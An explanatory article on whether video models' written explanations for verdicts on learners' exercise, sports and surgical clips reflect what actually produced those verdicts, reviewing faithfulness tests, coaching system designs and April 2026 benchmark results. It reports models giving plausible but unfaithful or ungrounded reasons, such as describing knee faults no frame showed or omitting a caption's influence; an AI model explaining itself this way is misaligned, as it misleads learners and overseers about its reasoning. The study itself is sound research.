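# Step-by-step explanations from video models as feedback for learners: do they reflect what the model saw?

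## What does a video model do with a learner's video, and what would a faithful explanation be?

A video model is an AI system that takes text and frames sampled from a video and writes text in reply. It can describe scenes, answer questions about them, and coach learners. A learner uploads a clip of a squat, a dive or a practice suture, and the model returns a score, a skill level, or the words "correct form" as its verdict on the attempt. It also gives an explanation, which here means any text the learner reads as the reason for the verdict. Researchers use the term action quality assessment for judging from video how well someone performed an action.

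Learners act on the model's reasons, such as "your knees cave inward as you stand up", because a score of 6 out of 10 alone gives them nothing to practise. Anyone with the clip can check whether the knees caved inward, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the knees affected the score. Most such experiments have used general questions about videos or still images, not clips of learners.

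### From clip to comment

A phone records perhaps 30 pictures a second, and a video model usually receives far fewer. According to Google's documentation as of September 2026, its Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, and fast action may lose detail at that rate. Researchers often fix the number of frames instead. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) gave every model they tested 16 evenly spaced frames. Some commercial models take no video at all. OpenAI's specification page for GPT-6 Astra lists images as input and video as unsupported, so a developer has to cut the clip into stills and choose which ones to send.

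A vision encoder, a neural network that processes images, then converts each frame into tokens, the units in which a language model takes its input. Gemini uses 66 tokens per frame at low resolution and 258 otherwise. If those tokens divided the picture evenly, knees that fill a twentieth of the frame would get about three of the 66, or thirteen of the 258. The model also receives the soundtrack, at 32 tokens a second, so it could base its verdict on a voice in the background calling "knees out!"

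The language model now writes its reply one token at a time, and each choice depends on the frames, the question and everything it has written so far. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Drifts*, compare two ways of prompting for that reply. In the direct way the model produces an answer *a* with probability p(*a* | *q*, *v*), where *q* is the question and *v* the video. In the other it first writes a chain of thought *c*, the step-by-step reasoning that comes before an answer, and the probability of the whole reply becomes

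p(*c* | *q*, *v*) × p(*a* | *c*, *q*, *v*).

The second factor still depends on the video *v*, so both the frames and the wording of the question can affect the verdict in ways the written reasoning never mentions. The first factor doesn't guarantee that *c* is true, either. A language model has expectations from text alone (its language prior), and in a conversation about a beginner's squat, a sentence about knees is likely even before the model sees a frame.

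Two kinds of training can turn a general model into a coach. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of worked examples, such as squat clips with a coach's written comments, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that text like the examples becomes more probable. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, who fine-tuned small video models to write out their reasoning, note that this alone does not make the answer depend on the reasoning. Reinforcement learning has the model write several attempts at the same question, scores each attempt with a reward, and makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. In what they call the standard recipe for video reasoning models, the reward covers only the final answer and the format, so training raises the probability of a false sentence that precedes a right answer just as it would a true one.

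### A squat with a brief fault

For example, in a 3.5-second clip of one squat, the learner's knees cave inward for 0.2 seconds on the way up and then recover. A trainer in the room would probably notice.

Whether the model gets a frame showing the fault depends partly on chance. If *n* frames are evenly spaced over *T* seconds, and a fault lasts *d* seconds and occurs at a moment unrelated to the sampling, the probability that at least one frame shows the fault is *n* × *d* / *T*, up to a maximum of 1. For a 0.2-second fault in a 3.5-second clip, the probability is 34% with six frames, which are 0.58 seconds apart, and 91% with sixteen frames, which are 0.22 seconds apart. At Gemini's default of one frame per second, it is 20%.

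These numbers are generous, because a frame at the edge of the 0.2 seconds shows knees that have barely moved. Sixteen frames are also too far apart for two to fall within the fault, so at most one frame shows the movement, with a normal frame on either side. Sampling ten frames a second, or 35 for the clip, would guarantee two.

A developer can ask for that, since Google allows custom frame rates. In a newer "agentic" mode, the model itself chooses which stretches of a video to load and how densely to sample them. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, list split-second changes among the things "easily missed at 1 FPS" and describe resampling such moments at a higher rate. This ought to help with the squat if something prompts the model to look more closely. A request to check the knees on the way up does that, but "how was my squat?" may not if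 every frame looks fine in a coarse first pass.

Suppose the model gets six frames and none of them shows the knees caving inward. The model still answers the question about form. It may write "your knees stay in line with your toes throughout" or "your knees cave inward slightly as you rise", and either will sound equally sure. The frames support neither answer, because the first makes a claim about moments that no frame covers and the second describes a movement that no frame shows. Luo and colleagues found similar reasoning in answers to general video questions, where the steps followed logically but relied on details that were not in the video.

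### Three texts a learner may read

What appears on the learner's screen may be the raw chain of thought, a summary of it, or an explanation written separately.

The raw chain of thought is the reasoning exactly as the model wrote it. Researchers get it by running open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers receive it from the company's gpt-oss models. The main commercial services withhold it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation page for Claude Fable 5.2, says that no display setting returns it. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, also rules out access to it, and Google's guide to Gemini's thinking says that the system releases only summaries.

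All three companies make the summary optional. At Anthropic, a different model from the one that did the reasoning writes the summary, and recent Claude models return no summary unless the developer asks for one. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but readers have no original to compare them with. Google's *Gemini thinking* adds that a summary may be empty, for example because image latents, which are pictures in the model's internal numerical form, may have no text summary. This matters for a squat coach because the most important step is the one about the picture.

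Many learners probably read neither of these. An app can show them the model's ordinary reply, or its reply to a second request such as "explain this score to a beginner". The model writes these explanations separately from its earlier reasoning, and may not have that reasoning to draw on. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 drop the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so if a learner asks one of them "why a 6?", it answers without the reasoning behind the score. The video can also be lost. Google warns that in Gemini's agentic mode, a developer who manages the conversation history by hand and leaves out the video-loading steps loses the video and currently gets no error message. The model can then go on explaining a squat that is no longer in its input.

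A summary can therefore mislead because the raw reasoning may not reflect what produced the verdict, or because the summary may not reflect the raw reasoning. The raw chain of thought also needs to be tested for faithfulness, even though it comes first and looks like the process itself. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about models that process text, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the claim that a model explains itself by design should be tested like any other.

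### Correct, grounded, faithful, plausible, useful

The same paper is the usual reference for the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg took the two ideas from earlier writers, showed how often researchers confused them, and argued that this confusion is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the model reached that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

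A model's feedback on a learner's video can have five distinct properties. A verdict is *correct* when it agrees with what a competent judge would conclude from the whole clip. A statement is *grounded* when it is true of what the video shows. An explanation is *faithful* when it reflects what led the model to its verdict, *plausible* when a reader finds it convincing, and *useful* when reading it helps the learner do better. The table shows four possible outcomes for the squat clip, where the correct verdict is "fault".

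| What led to the verdict | What the learner reads | Correct | Grounded | Faithful | Plausible | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caption reading "first week of training"; one frame did show the knees | "Fault: your knees cave inward." | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Six frames that all missed the fault | "Correct form: your knees stay over your toes." | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| The frame that shows the knees | "Fault: the two pale patches in frame 9 are too close together." | yes | yes | yes | no | hardly |
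| The caption again | "Fault: your heels lift. Keep your feet flat and push your knees out." | yes | no | no | yes | probably |

The first row is troublesome because the learner can replay the clip, see the knees cave inward, and conclude that the coach is reliable, even though the remark about the knees played no part in the verdict. If the learner fixes the knees and uploads a new clip under the same caption, the verdict may well stay at "fault". We would need evidence about learners to know how much this matters to someone learning to squat, as opposed to someone auditing the model.

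In the second row the model is wrong, but the explanation accurately describes why, so it should count as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that we must be able to interpret wrong predictions as well as right ones. For the same reason, they advise against grading faithfulness by comparison with answers that people have supplied, because this rewards a model for giving the reasons a person would have given.

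The table leaves out the case where none of the six frames shows the fault, but the model still writes "your knees cave inward" because sentences like that are common in advice to beginners. The statement is grounded, since it is true of the video, but the model did not get it from the video. Someone who checks it against the clip will accept it, and the next learner, whose knees are fine, may get the same sentence.

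Jacovi and Goldberg think even an experienced coach couldn't tell which explanations are faithful by reading them. Anyone who could would already have to understand how the model works, which would make the explanation unnecessary. The coach's rating would measure plausibility instead. They make a similar point about usefulness with an invented system that highlights parts of a text as its "reasons". It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People who use it do better because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

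Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is much shorter than the model's computation, so it loses information, and anyone who searches long enough will find an input where the explanation doesn't match the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that proving a method "not faithful" by counterexample is too easy to be very useful, and that researchers should instead ask how faithful it is, for which tasks and which kinds of input. A video coach's explanations might be faithful enough to rely on when it judges squat depth, but hardly faithful at all when it judges brief knee movements.

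### How to test for faithfulness

Nobody can fully read a model's reasons from its internal numbers, so researchers test an explanation by its consequences. If it is faithful, it should let them predict which changes will alter the model's verdict and which will not.

One approach, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe as erasure, is to delete parts of the input and check whether the decision changes. Deleting the parts that the explanation marks as important should change it, and deleting the parts marked as unimportant should not. For the squat, this means blacking out the knees in the frame that shows the fault and running the model again. Any black rectangle may change the output of a model that has rarely seen one, so the test needs a control. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy supply one for video. Their models cite a box and a span of frames for each step of the reasoning. The researchers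 black out those boxes, then in a separate run black out boxes of the same size at random positions on the same frames, and compare how many correct answers change. The difference, which they call the cite gap, was much larger on computer-generated collision scenes than on everyday videos.

Either result of a masking test can mislead. If masking the knees leaves the verdict unchanged, the knees may have played no part in it, or the model may have found the same information in a neighbouring frame. The squat clip at 16 frames makes the second possibility less likely, because at most one frame shows the fault. If the verdict flips, the model needed those pixels, but it might have needed them just as much without writing an explanation. Masking tests whether the verdict depends on what the explanation points to, but it doesn't show that the model reached the verdict through the reasoning it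 wrote.

To test whether a model's verdict depends on its written reasoning, a researcher can edit the reasoning. For example, the researcher changes "the knees cave inward" to "the knees stay over the toes", lets the model continue from there, and checks whether the verdict changes too. If the verdict is still "fault", the sentence had little effect on it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) describe two weaknesses of this test in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. The model would not have written the edited text, so its behaviour afterwards may be untypical. The test also assumes that the verdict depends on the written reasoning alone, when some hidden factor could be driving both. With video, the frames are an obvious candidate for another influence, because they are still in the input alongside the false sentence about the knees.

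Balasubramanian and colleagues instead check whether the model discloses influences that the experimenter already knows about. Working with still images, they ask the same question twice with a cue added, such as a written hint or a thicker outline around one object. The cue points to the right answer in one version and to the wrong one in the other. When the answer follows the cue, they count the chain of thought as faithful only if it names the cue as a factor in the decision. If it dismisses the cue or never mentions it, it counts as unfaithful. A squat version of the test would use one clip with two captions, "first week of training" and "national champion". If the verdict changes with the caption but the explanation mentions only the knees, the explanation has left out the caption's influence. The method assumes little, but it covers only the influences somebody thought to test. Even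 when an explanation names the caption as a factor, the lighting could also have affected the verdict.

Some researchers instead test whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model's behaviour on a related question. If the explanation said a squat failed because the knees were unsteady, the model should pass the same squat with steady knees. Balasubramanian and colleagues object that this test assumes the model is consistent, when a model can explain each answer faithfully and still be inconsistent from one question to the next. Other researchers compare the explanation with importance scores, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the model's answer, but those scores may themselves be unfaithful.

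What the provider exposes determines which of these tests an outsider can run on a commercial coach. Masking requires only control over the clip, access to the verdict, and an explanation specific enough to identify what to mask. Outsiders can't edit the reasoning, because OpenAI returns it only in encrypted form and Anthropic's server ignores any text a developer writes into a hidden thinking block. Disclosure checks are only partly possible. For one model, Balasubramanian and colleagues had only OpenAI's summaries, which might leave out a cue that the model's reasoning mentioned. For Gemini, they prompted the model to repeat its reasoning in the final answer, but several of Anthropic's current models may refuse such a request.

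## How are explaining coaches built, and does the explanation produce the verdict?

Commercial providers hide their models' raw reasoning, so outsiders can only test indirectly whether an explanation produced the verdict. Researchers who build a coaching system usually publish how its parts connect, which can partly answer the question without a test. If no connection leads from the explanation to the verdict, the explanation can't have produced it.

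Published coaches follow four designs. In this table, an intermediate description is information that one part of the system passes to another, such as a list of joint angles.

| Design | Order of work | Can the explanation have produced the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Verdict from the video; separately, explanation from the video | No |
| Verdict first | Verdict from the video, then explanation from the video and the verdict | No |
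| Reasoning first | Explanation from the video, then verdict from the video and the explanation | Possibly |
| Intermediate description | Description from the video, then verdict, explanation or both from the description, usually with the video as well | Not by itself, but the description may have shaped both |

A "no" in the last column means that the explanation played no part in producing the verdict. It can still be faithful, just as a spectator can be right about why the referee blew the whistle, but somebody has to check that it is.

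All the systems below use recordings of people exercising, playing sports, performing or operating. Their developers were trying to improve feedback rather than test faithfulness, so most of the evidence comes from ablations, in which they remove or alter one part of a system and measure what changes.

### A verdict and a text side by side

*Explainable Action Form Assessment by Exploiting Multimodal Chain-of-Thoughts Reasoning* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a clear example of the parallel design, the Explainable Fitness Assessor. The system learns from the paper's dataset, CoT-AFA, which has 3,392 clips of 141 fitness and martial arts exercises. The clips average 3.5 seconds, and 2,242 show standard form while 1,150 show non-standard form.

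The system samples six frames from each clip, so few that it would miss most faults as brief as the one in the squat example. A video encoder turns the frames into features, lists of numbers summarising what the frames show. A text encoder does the same for five standard steps and a general instruction for the exercise. The system merges both sets of features, and three separate parts use the result. One classifier identifies the exercise, and another classifies the form as standard or non-standard. A text decoder generates the explanation word by word from the fused features and the words it has already generated.

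Qi and colleagues call this text a chain of thought, but the form classifier doesn't take it as input. A developer could delete the decoder from the finished system, or change what it writes, without changing any verdict. The decoder doesn't receive the verdict either, so the system could label a barbell row "standard" while explaining what is wrong with it.

The text may still be true, and even faithful, because the classifier and the decoder share their features. If those features encode a rounded back, the classifier may mark the clip down for it and the decoder may mention it. But the classifier can also rely on something the decoder never learned to describe. Qi and colleagues couldn't find enough clips of bad form online, so they filmed some themselves. If those clips show the same room, the classifier could learn to associate the room with bad form, while the decoder still described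 backs and elbows.

The model would write about backs and elbows because its training texts do. To make those texts, Qi and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 write the standard steps for each exercise. They then gave the steps, the clip and the quality label to a video model called VideoChat, which wrote the explanation. VideoChat was therefore justifying a verdict it had already been given. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL, checked each text for logic and for agreement with the clip, and eight people experienced in fitness training reviewed the results and corrected bad ones by hand.

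This checking should make the training texts better grounded, but it can't make them faithful to the Explainable Fitness Assessor's verdicts, because the reviewers compared each text with a clip and not with anything the system computes. The texts also contain little explicit reasoning. They average 102 words, and Qi and colleagues found 0.91 reasoning steps per text by looking for words such as "because" and "therefore".

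The ablations suggest that the wording of the explanations and the accuracy of the verdicts can vary separately. When Qi and colleagues removed the written steps, one measure of how closely the explanations match the reference texts fell from 33.3 to 29.9, while accuracy on form fell only from 81.8% to 81.2%, or about three clips in a test set of roughly 509. When they raised the training weight on recognising the exercise, relative to the other two tasks, from their chosen 3 to 15, accuracy on form dropped to 75.1%, or about 34 more errors. Yet the explanations matched the reference texts about as well as before, and slightly better on one of the four measures, which would be odd if the explanations produced the verdicts.

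The text can also go wrong if the system misidentifies the exercise. Qi and colleagues report that the finished system looks up the standard steps for whichever exercise it has recognised. It recognises the right one on 77.2% of test clips, so on nearly a quarter of them the decoder would work from the steps for a different exercise.

One of their own examples is a seated cable row with non-standard form. According to the reference text, the learner pulls the cable to the wrong place, near the lower ribs or upper abdomen. The system's feedback is instead that the grip is not wide enough. Another part of its feedback, "posture is not upright," is closer to the reference, which describes a rounded back.

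### Level first or commentary first

In *ProfVLM*, Bianchi, Staiano and Liotta (2026) train a small language model to write the verdict and the commentary as one text, without separate classifiers. Its input is eight frames from each of up to five cameras. The recordings show people cooking, dancing, climbing, or playing music, basketball or soccer. Each reply starts with one of four skill levels, from "Novice" to "Late Expert", followed by the commentary.

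The model writes the level before the commentary, so the commentary can depend on the level but not the reverse. This makes an outright contradiction less likely than in the parallel design. However, when the level is wrong, the model may write commentary that fits it.

The training commentaries are better than CoT-AFA's in one respect, because they are transcripts of experts talking about the recordings. But the experts were describing a performance rather than justifying a level. Most recordings appear in training several times, each time with a different comment but the same level. Bianchi and colleagues think this teaches the model that the level doesn't depend on how the commentary is phrased.

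They also tried the opposite order, which makes ProfVLM the only one of these systems with a version that writes its skill level after its reasons:

| What the model writes | Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Level, then commentary | 4,238 | 48.2% |
| Commentary, then level | 4,238 | 45.3% |
| Level only | 1,904 | 45.0% |
| Level, then commentary, with one random comment per recording | 1,904 | 40.7% |

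Bianchi and colleagues give two explanations for the drop from 48.2% to 45.3%. In training, the commentary-first model predicts the level after a real expert's comment, but in use it predicts the level after its own comment, and any oddities in that comment can cause errors. The level is also only a few words at the end of a long text, so it has little influence on training.

If the first explanation is right, the commentary affected the level, which it must do to be a faithful explanation of that level. The second explanation doesn't require this effect, and the experiment can't separate the two. A more direct test would be to paste one learner's commentary into another learner's reply and check whether the level changes. The drop may also be due to chance, since it amounts to about 14 of the 466 test recordings, and a test set of that size gives each accuracy figure a standard error of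 about 2.3 points.

A developer who picks the higher-scoring version will still have the model write the level before the commentary, so the commentary can't have produced the level. Bianchi and colleagues chose this design, although they criticise earlier systems for giving scores without modelling how experts reason.

The gain from 45.0% to 48.2% suggests that commentaries may be useful as training material, though the better model also had more than twice as many examples. Even if the commentaries caused the gain, they would have done so by improving the model's judgement in general. A learner still wouldn't know whether the comment on the screen explains the level shown above it.

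### Putting a description in between

The last design has the system first write down what it found in the video, in a form that later parts can use. Ji, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *From 3D Pose to Prose*, do this with joint angles in a fitness coach called BioCoach. The system estimates a 3D skeleton from the video, finds each repetition, and compares it with a reference movement. For a joint that should move, it calculates the deviation

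δ = | learner's angle − reference angle |

at key moments such as the deepest point of a squat. If δ falls outside the limits for that exercise, the system records a violation. It then puts a line such as "Right knee flexion insufficient (85° detected, 90° required)" into the prompt of a language model, which writes the feedback from that line, the learner's body measurements and features from the video.

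The rule produces a limited verdict before the language model writes anything, and the line in the prompt gives the exact reason the rule fired. No other system here offers a reason that is faithful by construction. But the reason is faithful only to the rule, which can miss things. A knee that caves inward for 0.2 seconds on the way up might pass a check made at the bottom of the squat. The angle can also be wrong, since loose clothing and awkward camera positions distort the skeleton. When the skeleton estimate is unreliable, BioCoach keeps the last valid pose and adds a warning to the text it gives the language model, so the feedback could cite an angle from an earlier moment.

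Ji and colleagues used BioCoach's module for supplying angles and violations to write the reference comments as well, replacing a trainer's "lower your body more" with "Knee flexion 85° (target: 90°)". Removing the module cut BioCoach's score for matching those comments from 0.312 to 0.133. The drop shows that the language model passes on much of the module's output, which is a good sign for faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the output is right or that it improves the coaching. When they trained and tested on the trainers' original comments, BioCoach scored 0.129 and the best earlier system 0.127.

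*Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback* (Nasriddinov, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts an instrument, an action and a tissue, such as "grasper, gently pull back, peritoneum", from ten seconds of video, the movement of the instruments and the type of operation. GPT-4o then writes one to three sentences of feedback. It is given ten video frames, summaries of the procedure and task, a list of surgical terms and a few examples, along with the predictions if the system is confident enough in them.

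GPT-4o scored 2.17 from video alone and 2.44 with the predictions, on a scale from 1 (opposite or unsafe) to 5 (a perfect match with what the human trainer said). The share of feedback scoring at least 3, which counts as admissible, doubled from 21% to 42%. So the predictions affect the text, though they are far from reliable. The system scored 0.74 for instruments, 0.63 for actions and 0.79 for tissues, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

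Nasriddinov and colleagues say that this structure gives clinicians reasons they can verify. A clinician can check whether the instrument is a grasper, but the three terms don't include a judgement. If GPT-4o writes that the trainee is pulling too hard, "too hard" must come from the frames, the examples or what it learned about surgery in training. The researchers also extracted the labels from what trainers said during 33 operations, so a label taken from "Use your grasper to gently pull back" may describe what the trainer wanted before the trainee was doing it.

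*Learning Skill-Attributes for Transferable Assessment in Video* (Ashutosh and Grauman, 2025) uses a description that does contain a judgement. Its system, CrossTrainer, first lists what the learner is doing badly, in general terms such as "balance" or "foot positioning". It learned these skill attributes from about 34,000 comments by coaches, which a language model had condensed into short phrases. CrossTrainer then writes feedback from the video and the list, with a note in the prompt that the list comes from an AI coach and "may contain mistakes".

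They also ran the most informative test of the link between description and text. Leaving the trained system alone, they replaced some of the predicted attributes with random ones and measured how well the feedback still matched the coaches' comments:

| Attributes replaced | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with coaches' comments | 57.8 | 56.2 | 54.9 | 53.1 | 50.2 | 49.6 |

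A version trained without attributes scored 52.3, which is higher than the system scores when half its attributes are wrong, so the feedback clearly depends on them. But replacing 70% of the attributes lowers the score by only 8 points. A simple system that returns the comment from the most similar training video scores 49.3, so phrases that suit almost any clip may account for much of the score. The test also doesn't show whether the feedback followed the random attributes, for instance by criticising balance when "balance" was on the list, or just got vaguer.

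Ashutosh and Grauman define CrossTrainer's skill level as a function of the video and the attributes, but in the system they built, a single layer calculates the level from video features alone. Learning to predict attributes shaped those features, but the layer doesn't receive the list of attributes. A learner who sees "early expert" next to "work on your balance" is therefore looking at two parallel outputs, although the system did use a description to produce the advice about balance.

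### Descriptions that nobody can read

*AIDE* (Ito, 2026) gives its language model a description in numbers rather than words. It coaches basketball and soccer from the positions and velocities of 17 points on the learner's body. During training, a first model compares the learner with an expert and passes the difference to the language model. A second model starts with the first model's weights but has no expert to compare with. In place of the difference, it produces 16 lists of numbers, which the prompt labels "the predicted technique analysis".

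A coach couldn't read this analysis, and it may not actually be an analysis. Ito says that the part that produces it mainly stabilises training and that its output only slightly refines the feedback. His ablations weakly support the claim about training. When that part started from random weights instead of inherited ones, the score for naming the right body parts fell from 43.5 to 36.0, but scores also varied by 5 to 9 points between training runs. The ablations compare separately trained models, so they don't show what a finished model would write if someone blanked out the 16 lists.

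AIDE also shows how a system's input limits what its feedback can be based on. In one example, it correctly tells a basketball player that he is "not jumping", which 17 moving points can show. In the same sentence, it says that he is not using his left hand to catch the ball. AIDE receives no information about the ball, so it must have guessed this from his posture or from what coaches usually say about basketball.

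### What an intermediate description guarantees

A readable description is useful because people can check it. A coach can pause the video and see whether the knee is at roughly 85°. If the feedback is wrong, a developer can see whether the measurement was bad or the language model misused a good one. Nobody can do this with the Explainable Fitness Assessor's fused features.

A correct description doesn't guarantee that the final feedback uses it. In BioCoach, CrossTrainer and the surgical system, the language model also receives the video or its features and has its own language prior, so it can omit the description's line about the knee and comment on the back instead. A developer could give the language model only the measurements. Any information about the attempt would then have to come from them, but the coach couldn't detect faults that the system doesn't measure, and the language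 prior could still add faults that the measurements don't support.

A less drastic option is to keep the video and test the link. In BioCoach, a developer could replace the line about insufficient knee flexion with one that lists 95° and no violation, then check whether the advice to bend the knee further disappears.

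## How well do video models judge a learner's performance?

A coaching system's advice about a learner's knees can match its own measurements exactly and still be wrong if the system misjudged the knees. In tests from April 2026, general models were only slightly better than chance at telling good exercise form from bad. Newer models do somewhat better but still miss many faults.

### What "slightly better than chance" means for a learner

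Suppose a learner does 100 squats, 30 of them faulty, and the model flags 20% of the faulty squats and 10% of the good ones:

| | Verdict "fault" | Verdict "correct form" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 faulty squats | 6 | 24 |
| 70 good squats | 7 | 63 |

The verdicts are right 69 times out of 100, but a model that always answered "correct form" would be right 70 times. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on each class. Here it is (20% + 90%) / 2, or 0.55. Always answering "correct form" scores (0% + 100%) / 2, or 0.5, and tossing a coin also scores 0.5 on average.

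This learner would never hear about 24 of the 30 faults, or four in five. Only 6 of the 13 flags would be right, and the other 7 would come with reasons for a fault that didn't happen. The praise is nearly worthless too. Before the verdict, the chance that a given squat is faulty is 30%, and after "correct form" it is still 24 in 87, or 28%. (How much false reassurance harms learning is a question for research on learners.)

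A model can also get a balanced accuracy of 0.55 by flagging too many squats as faulty, for example 90% of the faulty ones and 80% of the good ones. The learner would then spend most of the session correcting squats that were fine.

### The April 2026 tests

In *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?*, Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues (2026) tested general models on five existing collections of sports and exercise recordings. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google's most capable model, and two large open-weight models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Each was tested with and without extended reasoning, and none had extra training for the task. Most of the team works at Sword Health, a physiotherapy company that also funded the research.

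| Collection | Material | Task | Chance | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best open-weight result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-FMS | Still frames of 7 exercises | Answer multiple-choice questions about body position | 0.431 | 0.603 | 0.473 |
| EgoExo-Fitness | Videos of 12 exercises | Decide whether the person follows one guideline | 0.5 | 0.517 | 0.573 |
| Fitness-AQA | Videos of squats and overhead presses | Decide which of the listed errors are present | 0.5 | 0.560 | 0.556 |
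| FineFS | Figure skating jumps, spins and sequences | Predict the judges' grade, from −5 to 5 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| MTL-AQA | Competition dives | Predict the judges' average execution score, from 0 to 10 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

The first three rows give balanced accuracy. The last two give rank correlation, which is 1 when the model ranks the performances in the same order as the judges and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. Gemini's 0.06 on dives means its ranking was almost unrelated to the judges' ranking.

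Gemini did clearly better than chance only on the still frames. These may be easier because somebody has already picked the moment that matters, whereas a model watching a video has to find it. The size of the person in the picture may also matter. When Monte e Freitas and colleagues cropped the EgoExo-Fitness videos to the person exercising, Gemini's score rose from 0.517 to 0.600, although Qwen3-VL's didn't improve. Drawing a skeleton over the body rarely helped with the exercise questions. When the researchers replaced the skaters and divers with stick figures on a white background, the correlation between each model's scores and the judges' fell to nearly zero.

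### Two biases

To see what kind of mistakes the models made, Monte e Freitas and colleagues compared the share of answers that amounted to "correct execution" with the true share. On LLM-FMS and Fitness-AQA, the models gave such answers far too often, and their average scores for dives and skating were also too high. The LLM-FMS count is less certain because the team had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decide which answer to each question represented correct form.

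They suspect that the models fall back on what an exercise normally looks like. In the reasoning of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, they found sentences such as "The person is in a squat, so the trunk is likely parallel." Here the model infers the trunk's position from a language prior about squats. The sentence may be a faithful account of how the model reached its verdict, and a careful reader would notice the word "likely". But if an app shortened it to "your trunk is parallel", the learner would take it for an observation.

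The other bias is sensitivity to wording. Each guideline had a positive and a negative version, such as "The trunk should be parallel to the calf" and "The trunk not being parallel to the calf". Both describe the same standard, so swapping them shouldn't change the verdict on a clip. But on LLM-FMS and EgoExo-Fitness, the models labelled more attempts correct under the positive wording than under the negative one. On Fitness-AQA the effect was reversed, perhaps because a description of bad form made the learner's error look mild by comparison. Scores for diving and skating barely changed.

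So a developer who rewrites a coach's instructions may change some learners' verdicts without meaning to.

The lean towards "correct" isn't universal either. *FitAQA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested about a dozen models on clips of 30 bodyweight exercises, where 59% of the questions concerned a real error. GPT-5.5 found 48% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 81%. The share of flags that were right implies that GPT-5.5 also flagged about 27% of the correct cases and Gemini about 62%, so balanced accuracy is about 0.6 for both. Gemini missed fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but raised more false alarms, although the same Gemini model had erred towards "correct" in the earlier tests. Every other model found fewer than half of the errors.

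### Comparing two attempts

If bias were the main problem, asking models to compare two attempts should fix it. Monte e Freitas and colleagues showed the models two clips and asked which was the better attempt. Believing that squats are usually done correctly doesn't help a model choose, because the belief applies equally to both clips. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Gemini chose correctly 51% and 52% of the time on the two sets of fitness videos, and no other model got above 55%. Gemini reached 80% on still frames, but those questions were easier because the team had removed the borderline cases. The team concludes that the biases are real but don't explain most of the failure.

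The result for dives is a little more encouraging. Gemini picked the better dive 62% of the time, whereas scores with a rank correlation of 0.06 would put only about 52% of pairs in the right order. Comparing two dives may have revealed some ability that scoring them separately did not. Accuracy also rose considerably when the judges' scores were far apart. But a learner's successive attempts probably differ by very little, and the models did worst on close pairs.

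### Does it help to look first?

An obvious remedy is to make the model describe what it sees before it judges. Monte e Freitas and colleagues tried three such prompts. One told the model to analyse the images thoroughly before answering. Another asked for a detailed description and then an answer. The most elaborate asked for a general description, a list of things to check, such as joint angles, an analysis of each, an overall assessment and then the answer.

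All three prompts raised Gemini's balanced accuracy on EgoExo-Fitness, with the most elaborate one raising it from 0.517 to 0.550. On the other two exercise collections, they changed Gemini's score by less than 0.02 in either direction. For Qwen3-VL without extended reasoning, all three prompts lowered the score on all three collections, by up to 0.037. Results for skating and diving were also mixed. Step-by-step prompting can reduce accuracy on general video questions as well.

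A careful-looking description before a verdict shouldn't make a learner trust the verdict more. The same model produces both from the same frames, and if the description misses something, such as the learner's knees, the later steps will build on that mistake.

Worked examples helped more, but not reliably. One example per possible answer raised Gemini's score from 0.603 to 0.626 on still frames, and adding a high-scoring and a low-scoring dive as examples raised its correlation with the diving judges from 0.06 to 0.21. But on EgoExo-Fitness, examples lowered its score to 0.460, below chance. People seem to benefit more from examples. In *VideoNet*, Yadav, Salehi and colleagues tested whether people and models could recognise specialist actions such as a particular skating spin, which is simpler than judging how well somebody did it. Three example clips improved non-experts' accuracy by 13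 percentage points and the models' by only two or three.

### Seeing is harder than knowing

A model could misjudge a squat because it lacks information about correct form or because it can't detect what the learner is doing. Zheng and colleagues separated these possibilities with pairs of questions. For the perception question, the model chooses which of several neutral descriptions fits the clip, with no hint about which one describes correct form. For the judgement question, it then decides whether the learner performed the described aspect correctly.

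GPT-5.5 answered 51% of the perception questions correctly, while always choosing the description of correct form would have scored 41%. Next, the team put different information into the prompt for the judgement question and measured F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right:

| What GPT-5.5 received | F1 for finding errors |
|---|---|
| The video | 57.8 |
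| The video and its own answer to the perception question | 56.2 |
| The video and the true answer to the perception question | 94.4 |
| The true answer, without the video | 95.8 |

When told what the body was doing, GPT-5.5 almost always judged correctly whether that was a fault, and it did slightly better without the video. The team derived the correct judgements directly from the perception answers, so this task is more clear-cut than real coaching, but the result still clearly shows that the weakness is in perception. GPT-5.5 can write a convincing explanation of a fault from its knowledge of exercise, without seeing the learner.

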